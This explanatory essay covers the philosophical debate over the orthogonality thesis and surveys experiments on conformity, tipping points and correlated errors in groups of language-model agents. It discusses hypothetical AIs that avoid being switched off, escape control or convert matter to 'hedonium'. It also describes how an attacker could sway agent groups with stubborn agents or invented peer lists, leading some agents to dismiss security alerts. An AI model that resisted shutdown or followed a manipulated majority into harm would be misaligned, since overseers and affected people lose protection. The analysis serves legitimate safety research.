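The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021) argue in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* that the standard case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. Its first premise is that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control, and its second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They accept that an AI could escape control if it had general intelligence, the wide-ranging kind that people have, and that any goal can go with instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal. But they conclude that, because the premises rely on different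 kinds of intelligence, together they don't show that superintelligent AI is an existential risk.

Müller and Cannon imagine a much-improved version of the Go program AlphaGo. The real program plays brilliantly and threatens nobody, because it has no information about anything beyond the board. To become dangerous, the improved version would have to realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that can think about those things could not also think that some things matter more than winning at Go. People often do this. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both to enjoy the game, and let the child win.

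Häggström replies that an agent can consider a thought without accepting it. A superintelligent Go player could consider the claim that killing everyone has negative utility. But if its only goal is to win games, it takes "negative utility" to mean fewer wins, and the claim is false in that sense. More intelligence helps an agent reject false claims, so it might make this one harder to accept.

The same reasoning applies if a paperclip maximiser considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. It has to judge the switch by its current standard, the number of paperclips, and will usually find that switching means fewer of them. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as a stronger AI that threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the maximiser changes its goal, and promises it a mountain of paperclips if it does. The maximiser would then switch for the sake of the paperclips. Häggström also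 admits that his argument is partly circular, because it assumes that an agent can have a final goal that stays fixed when the agent reflects on it. That assumption would fail if moral truth motivated every sufficiently intelligent agent.

Müller and Cannon make a good case that a very capable agent could reflect on its goals, but they don't show what goals it would end up with. Their point may apply better to language models than to Häggström's maximiser, because the models' measured preferences are partly inconsistent. Reflection could resolve those inconsistencies in ways that are good or bad for people.

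Despite their objection, Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable AI with only instrumental intelligence could do very significant damage if people designed or used it badly. A group of agents that is merely fast and numerous would be AI of this kind.

### Could an agent learn its way to ethics?

Steve Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, tries to show, without assuming that every coherent reasoner is moral, that a superintelligence could be ethical. He starts by noting that even the goal "maximise paperclips" is vague. It is unclear whether staples count, or clips 20 nanometres long, which are too small to hold any paper. If a paperclip must have some chance of being useful, there must also be paper and someone to use it, which makes the AI much less threatening. Programmers cannot settle every such question in advance, so the AI must learn what its goal is.

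Petersen argues that an agent can learn a final goal by judging how well its goals fit with one another and with its beliefs. People do something like this when they work out what they really want from life. Petersen is answering the objection that an agent can't learn a final goal, because the standard it used to judge the new goal would be its real final goal.

Petersen argues that coherence extends over time. He borrows an example from the philosopher Sharon Street, in which a woman called Hortense doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays, so she books painful surgery for a Tuesday and saves money on the anaesthetic. She knows that when Tuesday comes she will care very much and try to cancel, so she may need to hire thugs to drag her there. A coherent agent has to treat its future selves as partners instead. Software that can copy and rewrite itself has no sharp line between its future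 selves and its descendants. There is also no sharp line between its earlier versions and the people who made it, who in turn share goals with other people. Petersen thinks an agent that tried to make all these goals cohere would be doing something very close to ethics.

He gives about a 30% chance that superintelligences will automatically be ethical. The argument needs many steps, and he says it fails for a simple goal the AI doesn't have to learn, such as making as many copies as possible of one precisely specified object. He also mentions the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a perfectly coherent Caligula could devote himself to maximising suffering.

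The weakest step in the argument seems to be the one from knowing other people's goals to giving them weight. An agent can make a set of goals coherent by dropping the ones that conflict with its own. People know natural selection shaped them to reproduce, yet many use contraception without feeling inconsistent. An AI might likewise use its makers' purposes to work out what they meant by "paperclip" without gaining a reason to care about those purposes.

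Today's agents fit part of Petersen's account, since they learn their goals from human language and feedback. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) argues against simply assuming that a superintelligence would have a primitive grasp of morality or of instructions. It cites Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini, who found that language models' moral understanding makes them much less prone to exploit a badly worded goal. This is good evidence against a scenario in which a machine takes its goal literally and kills people because nobody told it not to, but weaker evidence against one in which a model understands people's wishes and gives them little weight.

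*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025), a test built from science fiction, treats its results as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and goals are independent, because common sense seemed to come with general ability. But the companies that make capable models also train them to behave well, so ability and good behavior would appear together even if the thesis were true. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the paperclip story highly unrealistic because evolved intelligence comes with values: what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish. But those values need not include kindness. A bat and the moth it hunts may both have them without either caring about the other's welfare.

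### Would a morally wiser agent favour people?

Both sides mostly assume that an agent with better morals would be good for humanity. Häggström points to a passage in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) that gives a reason to doubt this. If the moral truth is that only pleasure and suffering count, a superintelligence acting on it would have strong reason to turn all the matter it could reach into "hedonium", whatever arrangement produces the most pleasure per kilogram and second. Human brains are far from that arrangement, so everyone would die. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which perhaps the Milky Way would be kept for people and animals and the other galaxies converted.

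Thomas Metzinger (2017) reaches a troubling result without assuming any moral truths. In *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*, he imagines a superintelligence that fully respects human values and tries to make them consistent. It discovers that conscious creatures suffer far more than they notice, because evolution has biased them towards existing. It also finds that people consider relieving suffering more urgent than adding to happiness. It concludes that it would be best if no more conscious beings came to exist on Earth.

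Metzinger stresses that this is a thought experiment, not a prediction, and that the claim about suffering may be false. The AI might help people change their brains so that they suffer less. Anti-natalists, who think it wrong to bring new people into existence, generally don't favour killing those already alive.

The answer depends largely on how much weight an agent gives to suffering. Suppose a life contains 60 units of happiness and 40 of suffering. If the two count equally, the life's value is +20. If suffering counts double, it is −20. So two agents could agree on how much happiness and suffering that life contains and still disagree about whether it was worth starting.

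Lukas Gloor makes a similar objection in *A reply to Thomas Metzinger’s BAAN thought experiment*. He suspects there is no single correct way to teach an AI ethics, so the result depends on what its creators built in. If the AI infers values from what people choose, it will never conclude that their attachment to life is a bias. If it works out what they would want after reflection, it can resolve their inconsistencies in many ways. Gloor adds that counting only happiness and suffering leaves out people's goals and what gives their lives meaning.

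Many moral views would firmly protect people, for instance by forbidding an agent to kill them whatever the benefits. Others would lead to smaller conflicts, such as an agent refusing to help run a slaughterhouse. But anyone who expects moral insight to keep people safe has to assume both that such insight exists and that it favors keeping them safe. Müller and Cannon respond that if human extinction were ethically best, calling it a "risk" would make little sense. People who wanted to go on living would still have reason to fear it.

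### Possible and likely

The orthogonality thesis is a claim about which minds are possible. Bostrom notes that it doesn't imply that any particular goal would be easy to build into a superintelligence. *Arguing orthogonality, published form* defends a narrower version that is closer to engineering. It argues that if people can build human-level AI, they can build it with an extremely broad range of goals, and that the same is true of any superintelligence they could build directly or indirectly. Even this version doesn't show which goals people will build into AI.

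*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, criticizes people for concluding that hostile AI is likely because it is possible. Developers choose training data, reward some conduct and discourage other conduct, and test the result, rather than picking a goal at random from all possible goals. These efforts can fail, but how often they fail is an empirical question. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) draws a more careful conclusion from the orthogonality thesis, which is that great intelligence does not guarantee that an AI will care about human welfare or the moral good.

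Other positions lie between the view that goals are completely independent of intelligence and the view that every intelligent agent will be drawn to a single moral truth. Häggström, following a suggestion by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, describes an agent's goal as changing while the agent reflects. Reflection might be able to lead to almost any final goal, to only one, or to a limited number. If the number is limited, developers would have to give the agent a starting goal close enough to a good final goal for reflection to lead it there.

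The thesis also counts against the argument about damage to the planet. If the thesis is right, intelligence and knowledge don't by themselves give an agent good or bad aims. An agent that cares about people can learn everything about deforestation and use that knowledge to help them stop it.

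## How does a crowd of agents settle on one opinion?

A group of agents can settle on a position that its members would not choose alone. The third premise requires the agents' opinions to converge, which does not require a vote or a leader. It can be enough for each agent to see what the others think before it answers.

In the experiments by Geng and colleagues, agents changed their minds after another model argued with them. In *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026) showed agents only each other's opinions, without any arguments. Their standard group had 50 instances of one language model, each holding one of two opposed opinions. At each step, they picked one agent at random, showed it a list of all the other agents and their opinions, and asked which opinion it wanted to support. The agent replied with only one of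 the two labels. It had no memory of earlier steps, and the list left out its own current opinion. The researchers gave the agents new random names and shuffled the list every time, so no agent could gain influence from its name or position in the list.

They ran nine models on 100 pairs of opinions. Most pairs were political, such as gun control against gun rights, and a few were trivial, such as cats against dogs. A single number describes the state of the group:

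m = (Na − Nb) / N

Here Na and Nb are the numbers of agents that support each opinion, and N is the size of the group. m is 0 when the group is evenly split and +1 or −1 when it is unanimous.

One pair of opinions was "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification". When 50 instances of Google's Gemma 3 27B began evenly split, they consistently moved to self-identification. When 35 of the 50 began on the side of sex classification, some runs still ended near-unanimous for self-identification, while others ended near-unanimous for sex classification. When 45 began on the side of sex classification, almost every run stayed there. De Marzo and colleagues use the term "collective misalignment" for cases where a group settles on the opinion opposed to the one its members lean towards when evenly split.

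### The pull of the majority

To find out why this happens, De Marzo and colleagues measured how often an agent picked the first opinion at each value of m. For almost every model and pair, the results followed one S-shaped curve:

P(m) = ½{tanh[β(m + h)] + 1}

The function tanh is zero at zero, rises steeply there, and flattens out towards +1 and −1 on either side. The number β is the majority force. At β = 0 the agent picks at random, and at a high β even a slim majority makes the agent's choice nearly certain. The number h is the agent's bias. An agent with h = 0.1 treats an even split as an unbiased agent would treat a 55% majority for the first opinion. Physicists use the same formula, known as the Curie-Weiss model, for a magnet whose atoms tend to line up with one another while an outside field pushes them in one direction.

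Suppose β = 2 and h = 0.1, so the agents lean slightly towards the first opinion.

| m | Share of the group holding the favoured opinion | Chance that the next agent picks it | Direction of the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 60% | towards the favoured opinion |
| −0.1 | 45% | 50% | towards the favoured opinion |
| −0.2 | 40% | 40% | at the tipping point |
| −0.3 | 35% | 31% | away from it |
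| −0.6 | 20% | 12% | away from it |
| −0.93 | 3.5% | 3.5% | settled |

If the group starts evenly split, the agents' bias moves it to the opinion they favour. If fewer than about 40% of agents hold that opinion at the start, each update tends to make it rarer. The group then settles near m = −0.93, where an agent picks the favoured opinion only about 3.5% of the time. The agents are still just as biased towards it, but the majority's influence is stronger.

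### When a group can stay stuck

How strong must the bias be to rule this out? An agent that picks the first opinion adds +1 to the count and one that picks the second adds −1, so the next agent adds 2P(m) − 1 on average, which equals tanh[β(m + h)]. The group stops drifting when this matches its current state:

m = tanh[β(m + h)]

On a graph of both sides of the equation against m, the left side is a straight line with a slope of 1, and the right side is an S-curve with a steepest slope of β. If β is 1 or less, the line and the curve meet only once, on the side of the opinion the agents favour, so the group always ends up leaning the way its members do. If β is above 1, they can meet three times. The outer two points are stable states, one for each opinion, and the middle one is the tipping point between them.

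A stronger bias slides the curve sideways until the tipping point and the unfavoured stable state merge and vanish. Just before they vanish, the line touches the curve without crossing it, so the two slopes are equal. The slope of the curve is β(1 − tanh²[β(m + h)]). Since tanh[β(m + h)] equals m at a steady state, equal slopes mean that β(1 − m²) = 1, and therefore |m| = √(1 − 1/β). The steady-state equation also gives h = (1/β)·artanh(m) − m, where artanh undoes tanh. Combining the two gives the limit. A group can stay stuck against its own bias if β is above 1 and

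|h| < √(1 − 1/β) − (1/β)·artanh√(1 − 1/β)

For β = 2, the square root is 0.707 and its artanh is 0.881. Half of 0.881 is 0.441, so the limit is 0.707 − 0.441, or about 0.27. The group in the table, with h = 0.1, is well below this limit. A group with h = 0.3 would return to its favoured opinion from any starting point. The limit rises from 0.14 at β = 1.5 to 0.43 at β = 3, so agents that follow the majority more closely need firmer opinions to avoid this trap. A long run of chance choices could eventually free a finite group, so physicists call such a state metastable rather than stable.

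More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell within the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini and about 30% for ChatGPT. The Gemini model was 2.5 Flash-Lite with reasoning switched off, and the ChatGPT model was GPT-5 mini with minimal reasoning. Both are small, cheap versions, so the percentages may not hold for stronger models or for agents that think before answering. De Marzo and colleagues checked the limit by starting groups with 95% of the agents on the unfavoured side. Groups within the limit mostly stayed there, and groups outside it moved to the favoured side. The pair of renewable energy and fossil fuels was outside the limit for Gemma, and its groups chose renewable energy from every starting point. The S-shape also appeared with five different wordings of the prompt and in groups of 20 to 500 agents, although changing the wording could move a particular pair across the limit.

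### What "misaligned" means here

De Marzo and colleagues compare a group's opinion with the model's own leaning, not with anything people want, so their experiment doesn't establish their claim that a tipped population "would systematically deviate from human values". A group that leans towards coffee but gets stuck on tea is misaligned by their definition. If a model leaned towards something harmful, a group stuck on the opposite opinion would be safer than one that followed the model's leaning.

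The agents' choice of label also had no consequences. The prompt contained no facts about the question, so an agent had little to respond to besides its own bias and the head count. The head count would probably matter less to an agent deciding whether to delete a customer's files, because it would also have instructions, evidence and a task in its context.

The formula is somewhat reassuring about the worst decisions, because a strong bias against them protects a group. In tests by Mazeika and colleagues, larger models strongly disfavoured an AI gaining power by coercion. If that preference is as strong in a group, no majority could keep the group in favour of such coercion for long after outside pressure ended. This remains a guess, because De Marzo and colleagues' list included no pair of opinions about this. Under the formula, the risk is mainly in questions on which a model has no firm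 view, and agents meet many of those in their work.

### Stubborn agents and the memory of a group

Agents that never change their answer can push a group past its tipping point. De Marzo and colleagues added 35 stubborn supporters of "biological sex classification" to 50 ordinary Gemma agents. The ordinary agents adopted that opinion and kept it after the researchers removed the stubborn ones. When the researchers repeated the experiment with stubborn supporters of fossil fuels, even 225 of them had no lasting effect, and the 50 ordinary agents returned to supporting renewable energy.

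The same formula predicts how many stubborn agents are needed to change a group's opinion. Ordinary agents respond to M, the average opinion of everyone they can see, including the stubborn agents, so the condition becomes m = tanh[β(M + h)]. With β = 2 and h = 0.1, a group that holds its favoured opinion switches once there are about 28 stubborn opponents for every 100 ordinary agents, or 15 for a group of 50. After the stubborn agents leave, the group stays near m = −0.93. Six stubborn agents with the opposite view would be enough to bring it back, because the bias favours their opinion. The thresholds that De Marzo and colleagues observed clustered around these predictions, and in some cases fewer stubborn agents than 10% of the group were enough.

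In a further experiment, the researchers began with 30 stubborn agents on one side, reduced the number step by step to zero, built it up to 30 on the other side, and then reversed the whole process. With the same number of stubborn agents present, the group could hold either opinion, depending on which side had previously been under pressure. Physicists call this hysteresis. No agent remembered anything, but each one read the list of current opinions before answering, and that list preserved the effect of earlier pressure.

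An attacker could exploit this without changing a model's weights or training data. The attacker might not need many agents, since a minority that posts far more often than everyone else can look like a majority. An attacker could also fool a single agent by showing it an invented list of peers.

Human groups have tipping points too. According to *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping and Convergence* (2026), Centola and colleagues showed this experimentally for social conventions in 2018, and in 2025 Ashery and colleagues found that committed minorities could also overturn conventions among language-model agents. But according to the paper, such agents behave inconsistently in social simulations, so their resemblance to human groups is a poor basis for predicting what people would do.

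### Conventions and the size of the group

Every agent in De Marzo's groups could see all the others. Agents can also reach a consensus by meeting one partner at a time. Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* using the naming game, a standard model of how conventions form. Two randomly chosen agents each pick one of two words without seeing the other's choice. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings. The researchers prompt each agent to maximise its own points and don't mention the wider group.

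The researchers tested four models on eleven pairs of words with social connotations, such as "man" and "woman". They compared the word a model tended to pick when its memory was empty with the word that groups of 24 agents agreed on. Interaction sometimes strengthened the model's initial leaning, sometimes produced a strong group preference when individual agents had none, and sometimes reversed the preference they had. For "her" and "his", the models had nearly identical individual leanings, but groups of Qwen and Phi agents converged on "her" and groups of GPT-4o and Llama agents on "his".

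Group size could also change the result. Individual Llama agents preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more converged on "gay". If each agent's bias were fixed, a naming game could only amplify it, so the reversal must come from how a model's preference changes with its memory. For example, a model might pick "straight" slightly more often at first, but after a failed match switch to "gay" more readily than it switches back. The first few choices may decide the result in a pair, but agents in a larger group go through many failed matches before they agree, so the tendency to switch to "gay" has more time to take effect.

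Small groups are also less predictable, because a few early coincidences can decide the outcome. With GPT-4o choosing between "White" and "African", the share of runs that ended on "African" rose from 63% to 72%, 98% and 100% as the group grew. The size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words. To study groups that large, Flint and colleagues worked out a model's word probabilities for each of the 1,365 possible memories and drew choices from that table instead of running the model each time.

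For even larger groups they used an equation that tracks the share of agents in each memory state:

dxₖ/dt = −xₖ + Σᵢ Σⱼ xᵢxⱼPₖ(i, j)

Here xₖ is the share of agents with memory k, and Pₖ(i, j) is the probability that an agent with memory i will have memory k after meeting an agent with memory j. The first term represents agents leaving state k, and the double sum represents those entering it. In some cases unanimity on either word is stable, so the starting point affects which word the group settles on, as it does in De Marzo's groups. In others, unanimity is stable for only one word. For Llama with "less" and "more", it is stable for neither, and large groups keep using both. Groups therefore often converge, but they are not guaranteed to. Groups whose members all see one another can also fail to agree beyond a certain size.

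In the peer-reviewed version, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) let agents give each other brief reasons for their choices, and the collective preference still grew with group size. They use "misalignment" to mean a mismatch between individual and group preferences in a coordination game, which they say does not directly correspond to a conflict with human values. The agents earned the same number of points for agreeing on "his" as for agreeing on "her".

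### Who talks to whom

Agents on the internet will see only some of the other agents, often mainly those with similar views. Cau, Failla and Rossetti (2026), in *Collective Opinion Dynamics in Structured LLM Populations*, built networks of 100 agents that varied in homophily, the tendency to connect with similar agents. The networks ranged from ones where agents had links only to the opposing camp to ones where they had links only to their own. Neighbours debated whether a ship was still the same ship after every part had been replaced, and moved one step along a seven-point opinion scale when they accepted or rejected an argument.

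Llama agents that mostly met opponents quickly left their extreme positions and drifted towards agreeing that it was the same ship. When they met only agents who shared their opinion, several opinions survived to the end. Gemma agents barely changed their opinions in any network, and an even split lasted all 100 rounds. But when Cau and colleagues told each agent how opinions were distributed among its neighbours, opinions in the Gemma groups began to shift too. Learning what their neighbours thought affected the Gemma agents more than hearing an opponent's argument did.

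The majority did not always win. In Llama groups with this information, a camp of only 10 agents out of 100 that agreed with the statement grew rapidly in every network except the fully segregated one, and agreement became the most common opinion. Language models tend to be agreeable, and a strong leaning can defeat a nine-to-one majority, as it did with renewable energy in De Marzo's experiment. Cau and colleagues used two very small models, one topic and one network for each level of homophily. Their rules also forced an agent that rejected an argument to move its opinion further from its opponent's, and other rules might give different results.

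Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, found no leading model that moved away from its neighbours' views of its own accord, and concluded that groups of these models will not polarise spontaneously. To test whether agents that agree have influenced one another, Yang changed a neighbour's stated opinion and measured how far the agent followed. Agents did follow, but a control experiment suggested that they treated the neighbour's opinion as evidence rather than responding to social pressure. De Nobili (2026), in *Collective Alignment in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, offers another way to separate conformity from built-in bias, using agents that are arranged on a square grid and answer yes or no. Both methods help to distinguish a collective decision from a correlated error.

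### Can anyone predict a takeover by a committed minority?

*Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) used a task closer to real work. Twelve instances of Llama 3.1 8B monitored security alerts, and each had to keep an alert open for human review or dismiss it. As in the naming game, agents met in pairs, remembered their last five meetings, and earned points for matching their partner, so the instructions rewarded conformity from the start.

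Two of the alerts differed only in one minor log entry, which was missing from the first and arrived late in the second. A single agent dismissed the first alert 39% of the time and the second 34%. In a group, with no attacker present, the rates were about 26% and 54%. A test of single agents would have missed most of this gap. Neither answer was clearly wrong, though, and the small difference between the single-agent rates depended on which option the prompt listed first.

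Magistrali and Shani then replaced some of the agents with committed ones that always dismissed the alert. They wanted to forecast the effect from the group's ordinary records alone. From those records they calculated g(d), the average probability that an agent dismisses the alert when d of its last five partners did so. If k of the N agents are committed and the rest dismiss at rate r, a random partner dismisses with probability φ = [(N − k)r + k]/N. For example, if four agents always dismiss and the other eight do so 65% of the time, φ is about 77%. The forecast is the rate r that reproduces itself:

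r = Σ C(5, d) φᵈ (1 − φ)⁵⁻ᵈ g(d), summed over d from 0 to 5

The term C(5, d) counts the ways d of five partners can dismiss. For two, four and five committed agents, the forecasts were 59.9%, 65.4% and 68.0%, and the measured rates were 60.6%, 65.8% and 68.5%. The match is impressive, but the rates cover a narrow range, and Magistrali and Shani admit that a constant guess of 65% would also have passed their test. In groups of up to 48 agents, the forecasts stayed within five percentage points of the measured rates, though they were usually a little too high.

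When the researchers replaced the committed agents with ordinary ones, the group's average returned to roughly its earlier level, whether the pressure had lasted 5 rounds or 30. De Marzo's Gemma agents had stayed where the stubborn agents left them. The formula may explain the difference. The fitted response in the security task has a slope of at most 0.904 (though the margin of error reaches slightly above 1), so it allows only one steady state, like a curve with β below 1. Llama 3.1 8B also followed majorities comparatively weakly in De Marzo's tests. The agents' view of the group may also matter, since five remembered meetings give a much noisier picture of the majority than a complete list. The two results don't contradict each other, but recovery in one small model doesn't give us reason to expect it in others.

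A clear rule protected the group much better than a borderline judgement did. When the instructions forbade dismissing an alert with a missing record, and six committed agents gave no reasons, the others' dismissal rate stayed at about 1%. It rose to nearly 5% when the six added a persuasive explanation.

Letting ordinary agents see one another's reasons had mixed effects. For the alert with the missing entry, it cancelled the influence of three committed agents. For the other alert, it reduced the influence of six committed agents but raised the dismissal rate in groups without any committed agents from 56% to 62%. It also slightly shortened the time those groups took to reach the point where at least three-quarters of the ordinary agents kept dismissing the alert.

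### Testing groups

Anthropic acknowledges that the vast majority of AI safety research has studied single agents. Developers need single-agent tests because a model's own leaning partly determines where a group ends up. But a developer who tests only one agent at a time would not see the model give up that leaning when most other agents disagree.

One inexpensive check is to show a single agent invented lists of peers, with majorities of different sizes, and estimate β and h for the decisions it will face at work. This identifies the questions on which a group could get stuck, but it can't replace a test with real groups. When Magistrali and Shani used one agent's responses to invented histories to predict a group's behaviour, they overestimated the dismissal rate for the second alert by 18 percentage points. Their forecasts were much better when they used records of agents interacting.

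Testing only one group can also mislead. Llama agents choosing between "straight" and "gay" would show no reversal in a group of five but would in a group of six. Andrea Baronchelli, the senior researcher on the naming-game study, told Quadir, who wrote his university's account of it, that testers "have to sweep the range" of group sizes. De Marzo's results suggest that testers should also vary the starting split, and add stubborn agents and then remove them to see whether the group recovers. Cau and colleagues' results suggest that testers should use the model and the pattern of contacts that the agents will have in practice.

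None of these experiments gave the agents tools or let their choices affect anything outside the simulation. A test for deployed agents would also have to record what the group does after it agrees, and whether an agent that says it agrees with the majority still refuses to take a next step that would cause harm.

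## Does a group of agents judge better than one agent?

In most of the conformity experiments, agents chose between opinions or words, with no correct answer. For a question that has one, such as whether a filter stops a pathogen, a laboratory might reasonably prefer to ask a hundred agents rather than one. If groups judge better than individuals, agents that decide together should at least do less harm by mistake.

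The French mathematician Condorcet gave the classic argument for trusting groups in 1785, now known as the jury theorem. It concerns a vote between two answers, one of them right. Each voter must be more likely to be right than wrong, and the voters' errors must be independent, so that one voter's mistake doesn't make another's more likely. Under these conditions, the majority's accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. For an odd number n of voters who are each right with probability p, the chance that the majority is right is

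P = Σ C(n, k) pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over k from (n + 1)/2 to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways that k of the n voters can be right. If three voters are each right 60% of the time, all three are right in 21.6% of votes and exactly two in 43.2%, so the majority is right in 64.8%. The table shows how often the majority is right in larger groups and what happens when a condition fails.

| Voters | Independent, each right 60% of the time | Independent, each right 40% of the time | Each right 60% of the time, but all copy one judgement in half the votes | Each right on 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones |
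|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 60% | 60% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% | 62% | 59% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% | 68% | 54% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% | 79% | 50% |

If the voters all copy one judgement in half of the votes, the group is only as accurate in those votes as a single voter, who is right 60% of the time. With 101 voters, the group's overall accuracy is 0.5 × 98% + 0.5 × 60%, or 79%, and adding more voters cannot raise it above 80%.

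A group of instances of one model is closer to the case where half the questions are easy and half are hard. On a hard question, most instances lean towards the wrong answer, so adding voters makes that answer more likely to win. With 101 voters, the group gets almost every easy question right and almost every hard one wrong, which is worse overall than asking one agent. This happens even if the instances never communicate.

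Averaging numerical estimates has the same limit. If n agents are equally noisy and the errors of any two have a correlation of ρ, their average is as precise as that of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent agents. At a correlation of 0.1, the average of a thousand agents is only about as precise as that of ten independent ones.

### How alike are the models' mistakes?

Different language models often make the same mistakes, so combining models from different companies may not give a developer independent errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a Hugging Face leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. Two good models will often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong.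 The two models picked the same wrong answer 60% of the time on Helm and 42% on Hugging Face, compared with 33% and 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random.

Models from the same company or with the same architecture gave the same wrong answer more often. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even after the researchers adjusted for company and architecture. One model from Google and one from the company Writer, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong.

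The comparison with random picking may exaggerate the problem. Test writers make some wrong answers tempting, so even unrelated models would tend to choose the same ones. If the answer key is wrong, two good models that both give the true answer will appear to share a mistake, which could explain part of the link between accuracy and shared mistakes.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity with

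κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

Here c_obs is the probability that two models give the same answer, averaged over the questions, and c_exp is the same probability for two unrelated models with the same accuracy. Two unrelated models that each get 80% of four-option questions right would agree on 65.3% of them. They would both be right on 64% and pick the same wrong option on 1.3%. If two models with that accuracy agree on 80% of the questions, κ is about 0.42. A κ of 0 means that two models agree only as often as unrelated models would.

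Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. On two sets of questions, the more accurate groups had higher κ, a measure of how much models' mistakes overlap. Both sets were multiple-choice, like the leaderboards Kim and colleagues used, and the models are now old. Agents' mistakes in long tasks may be more varied, because there are more ways to go wrong.

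Shared mistakes also weaken the checks that agents make on one another. Goel and colleagues had nine models mark other models' written answers without an answer key. The nine models generally gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5 72B marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers as correct and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama did better on the multiple-choice version of the test (51% against 41%).

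Kim and colleagues simulated the effect on hiring. Each of 20 firms let a randomly chosen model rank the applicants for the same kind of job, then interviewed the top quarter. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with an expected 0.3% if every firm had ranked them at random. Firms that judged well would also agree about unsuitable applicants, so not all of that gap is error. But every firm may reject someone whom most of the models misjudge, without any coordination between firms or agents.

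### When other agents disagree

Agents lose some of their independence when they see one another's answers. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) had one agent make the final decision on questions with known answers, after showing it the answers and reasons of five peers. They told some of the peers to argue for a particular wrong answer. Most models withstood one or two such peers, but their accuracy fell sharply with three. When all five argued for the wrong answer, Gemma 3 12B was right less than 10% of the time.

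Giving way to three peers can be reasonable. Suppose an agent is right about yes-or-no questions 80% of the time and believes that its five peers are equally reliable and independent. Each vote for an answer then multiplies the odds in that answer's favour by 0.8/0.2, or 4. If two peers disagree with the agent, the vote is four to two for its answer, counting its own vote, and it should be 94% confident. If three disagree, the vote is tied and its confidence should drop to 50%. If four disagree, it should drop to 6%. A careful reasoner would therefore also start to give way at about three. It would be wrong, however, to treat the peers as independent when they are following the same instruction or running on the same model.

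Being swayed by the length of an argument is harder to defend. On most tasks, a single misleading peer lowered accuracy more when it wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence. For Qwen2.5 14B, accuracy fell by about ten percentage points on questions about social groups where the text supplied the information needed to answer. Larger models were also more persuasive opponents than smaller ones from the same family. Ko and colleagues mostly tested small or older models, though a reasoning model in the same position was similarly vulnerable.

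### When each agent knows something different

Agents that divide a job usually learn different facts. Suppose three agents are choosing a supplier. All three know the same two good things about one company, and each has found a different problem with it. Together they have three reasons against the company and two in its favour, but they will choose it if they discuss only what they all know.

Li, Naito and Shirado (2025) built 65 tasks of this kind, called HiddenBench, and tested 15 models. Groups whose members each held some of the facts chose correctly 30.1% of the time, compared with 80.7% for a single agent with all the facts. The agents didn't consider what others might know but hadn't mentioned, so they agreed too early, based on the facts they shared. Splitting a task among agents can also hurt performance when each step changes what the next one requires. The Decoder reported that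 a different Kim and colleagues (2025) found that multi-agent systems performed up to 70% worse on such planning tasks, because context gets lost as agents pass information along.

In *Flag Game*, Pavlova and Tanaka (2026) hid one of 28 national flags from groups of different sizes and gave each agent a random piece covering a sixteenth of it. A piece showing only white and red could come from the flag of France or Peru. The agents met in pairs, and one told the other which country it believed the flag belonged to and gave a one-sentence reason. In groups of GPT-4o agents, the average share with the right country rose after they talked, and the final share was highest in groups of 16.

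The smaller and larger groups failed in different ways. About half of the games with 4 agents and half of those with 16 ended in agreement on the right country. Roughly 30% of the games with 4 agents ended in agreement on a wrong country. With 128 agents, no game ended in agreement on a wrong country, but nearly 60% ended with the group split between countries and only about 40% in agreement on the right one. There were about 40 games at each size, so small differences could be chance.

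Pavlova and Tanaka explain the change by the evidence a group receives. If a fraction a of the possible pieces clearly identifies the right country, the probability that a group of N agents has none of those pieces is (1 − a)ᴺ. Suppose 20% of the pieces clearly point to France and 3% misleadingly point to Peru. A group of 4 has a 41% chance of having no clear evidence for France, and a group of 16 has a 3% chance. The chance that at least one agent has a misleading piece is 11% with 4 agents, 39% with 16 and 98% with 128. Agents with clear evidence tend to keep their answer and repeat it, so a large group usually has some agents who keep arguing for France and others who keep arguing for Peru.

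This explains why large groups split, but not why average accuracy peaks. Pavlova and Tanaka's mathematical model produced a peak only when they gave it the mix of evidence from the actual games, and that peak came at 32 agents. They call the game a toy model. NTT Research's *How Many AI Agents Are Too Many?* (2026), a press release about an earlier version, advised companies that AI teams have an optimal size, but the number 16 has no special meaning for other tasks.

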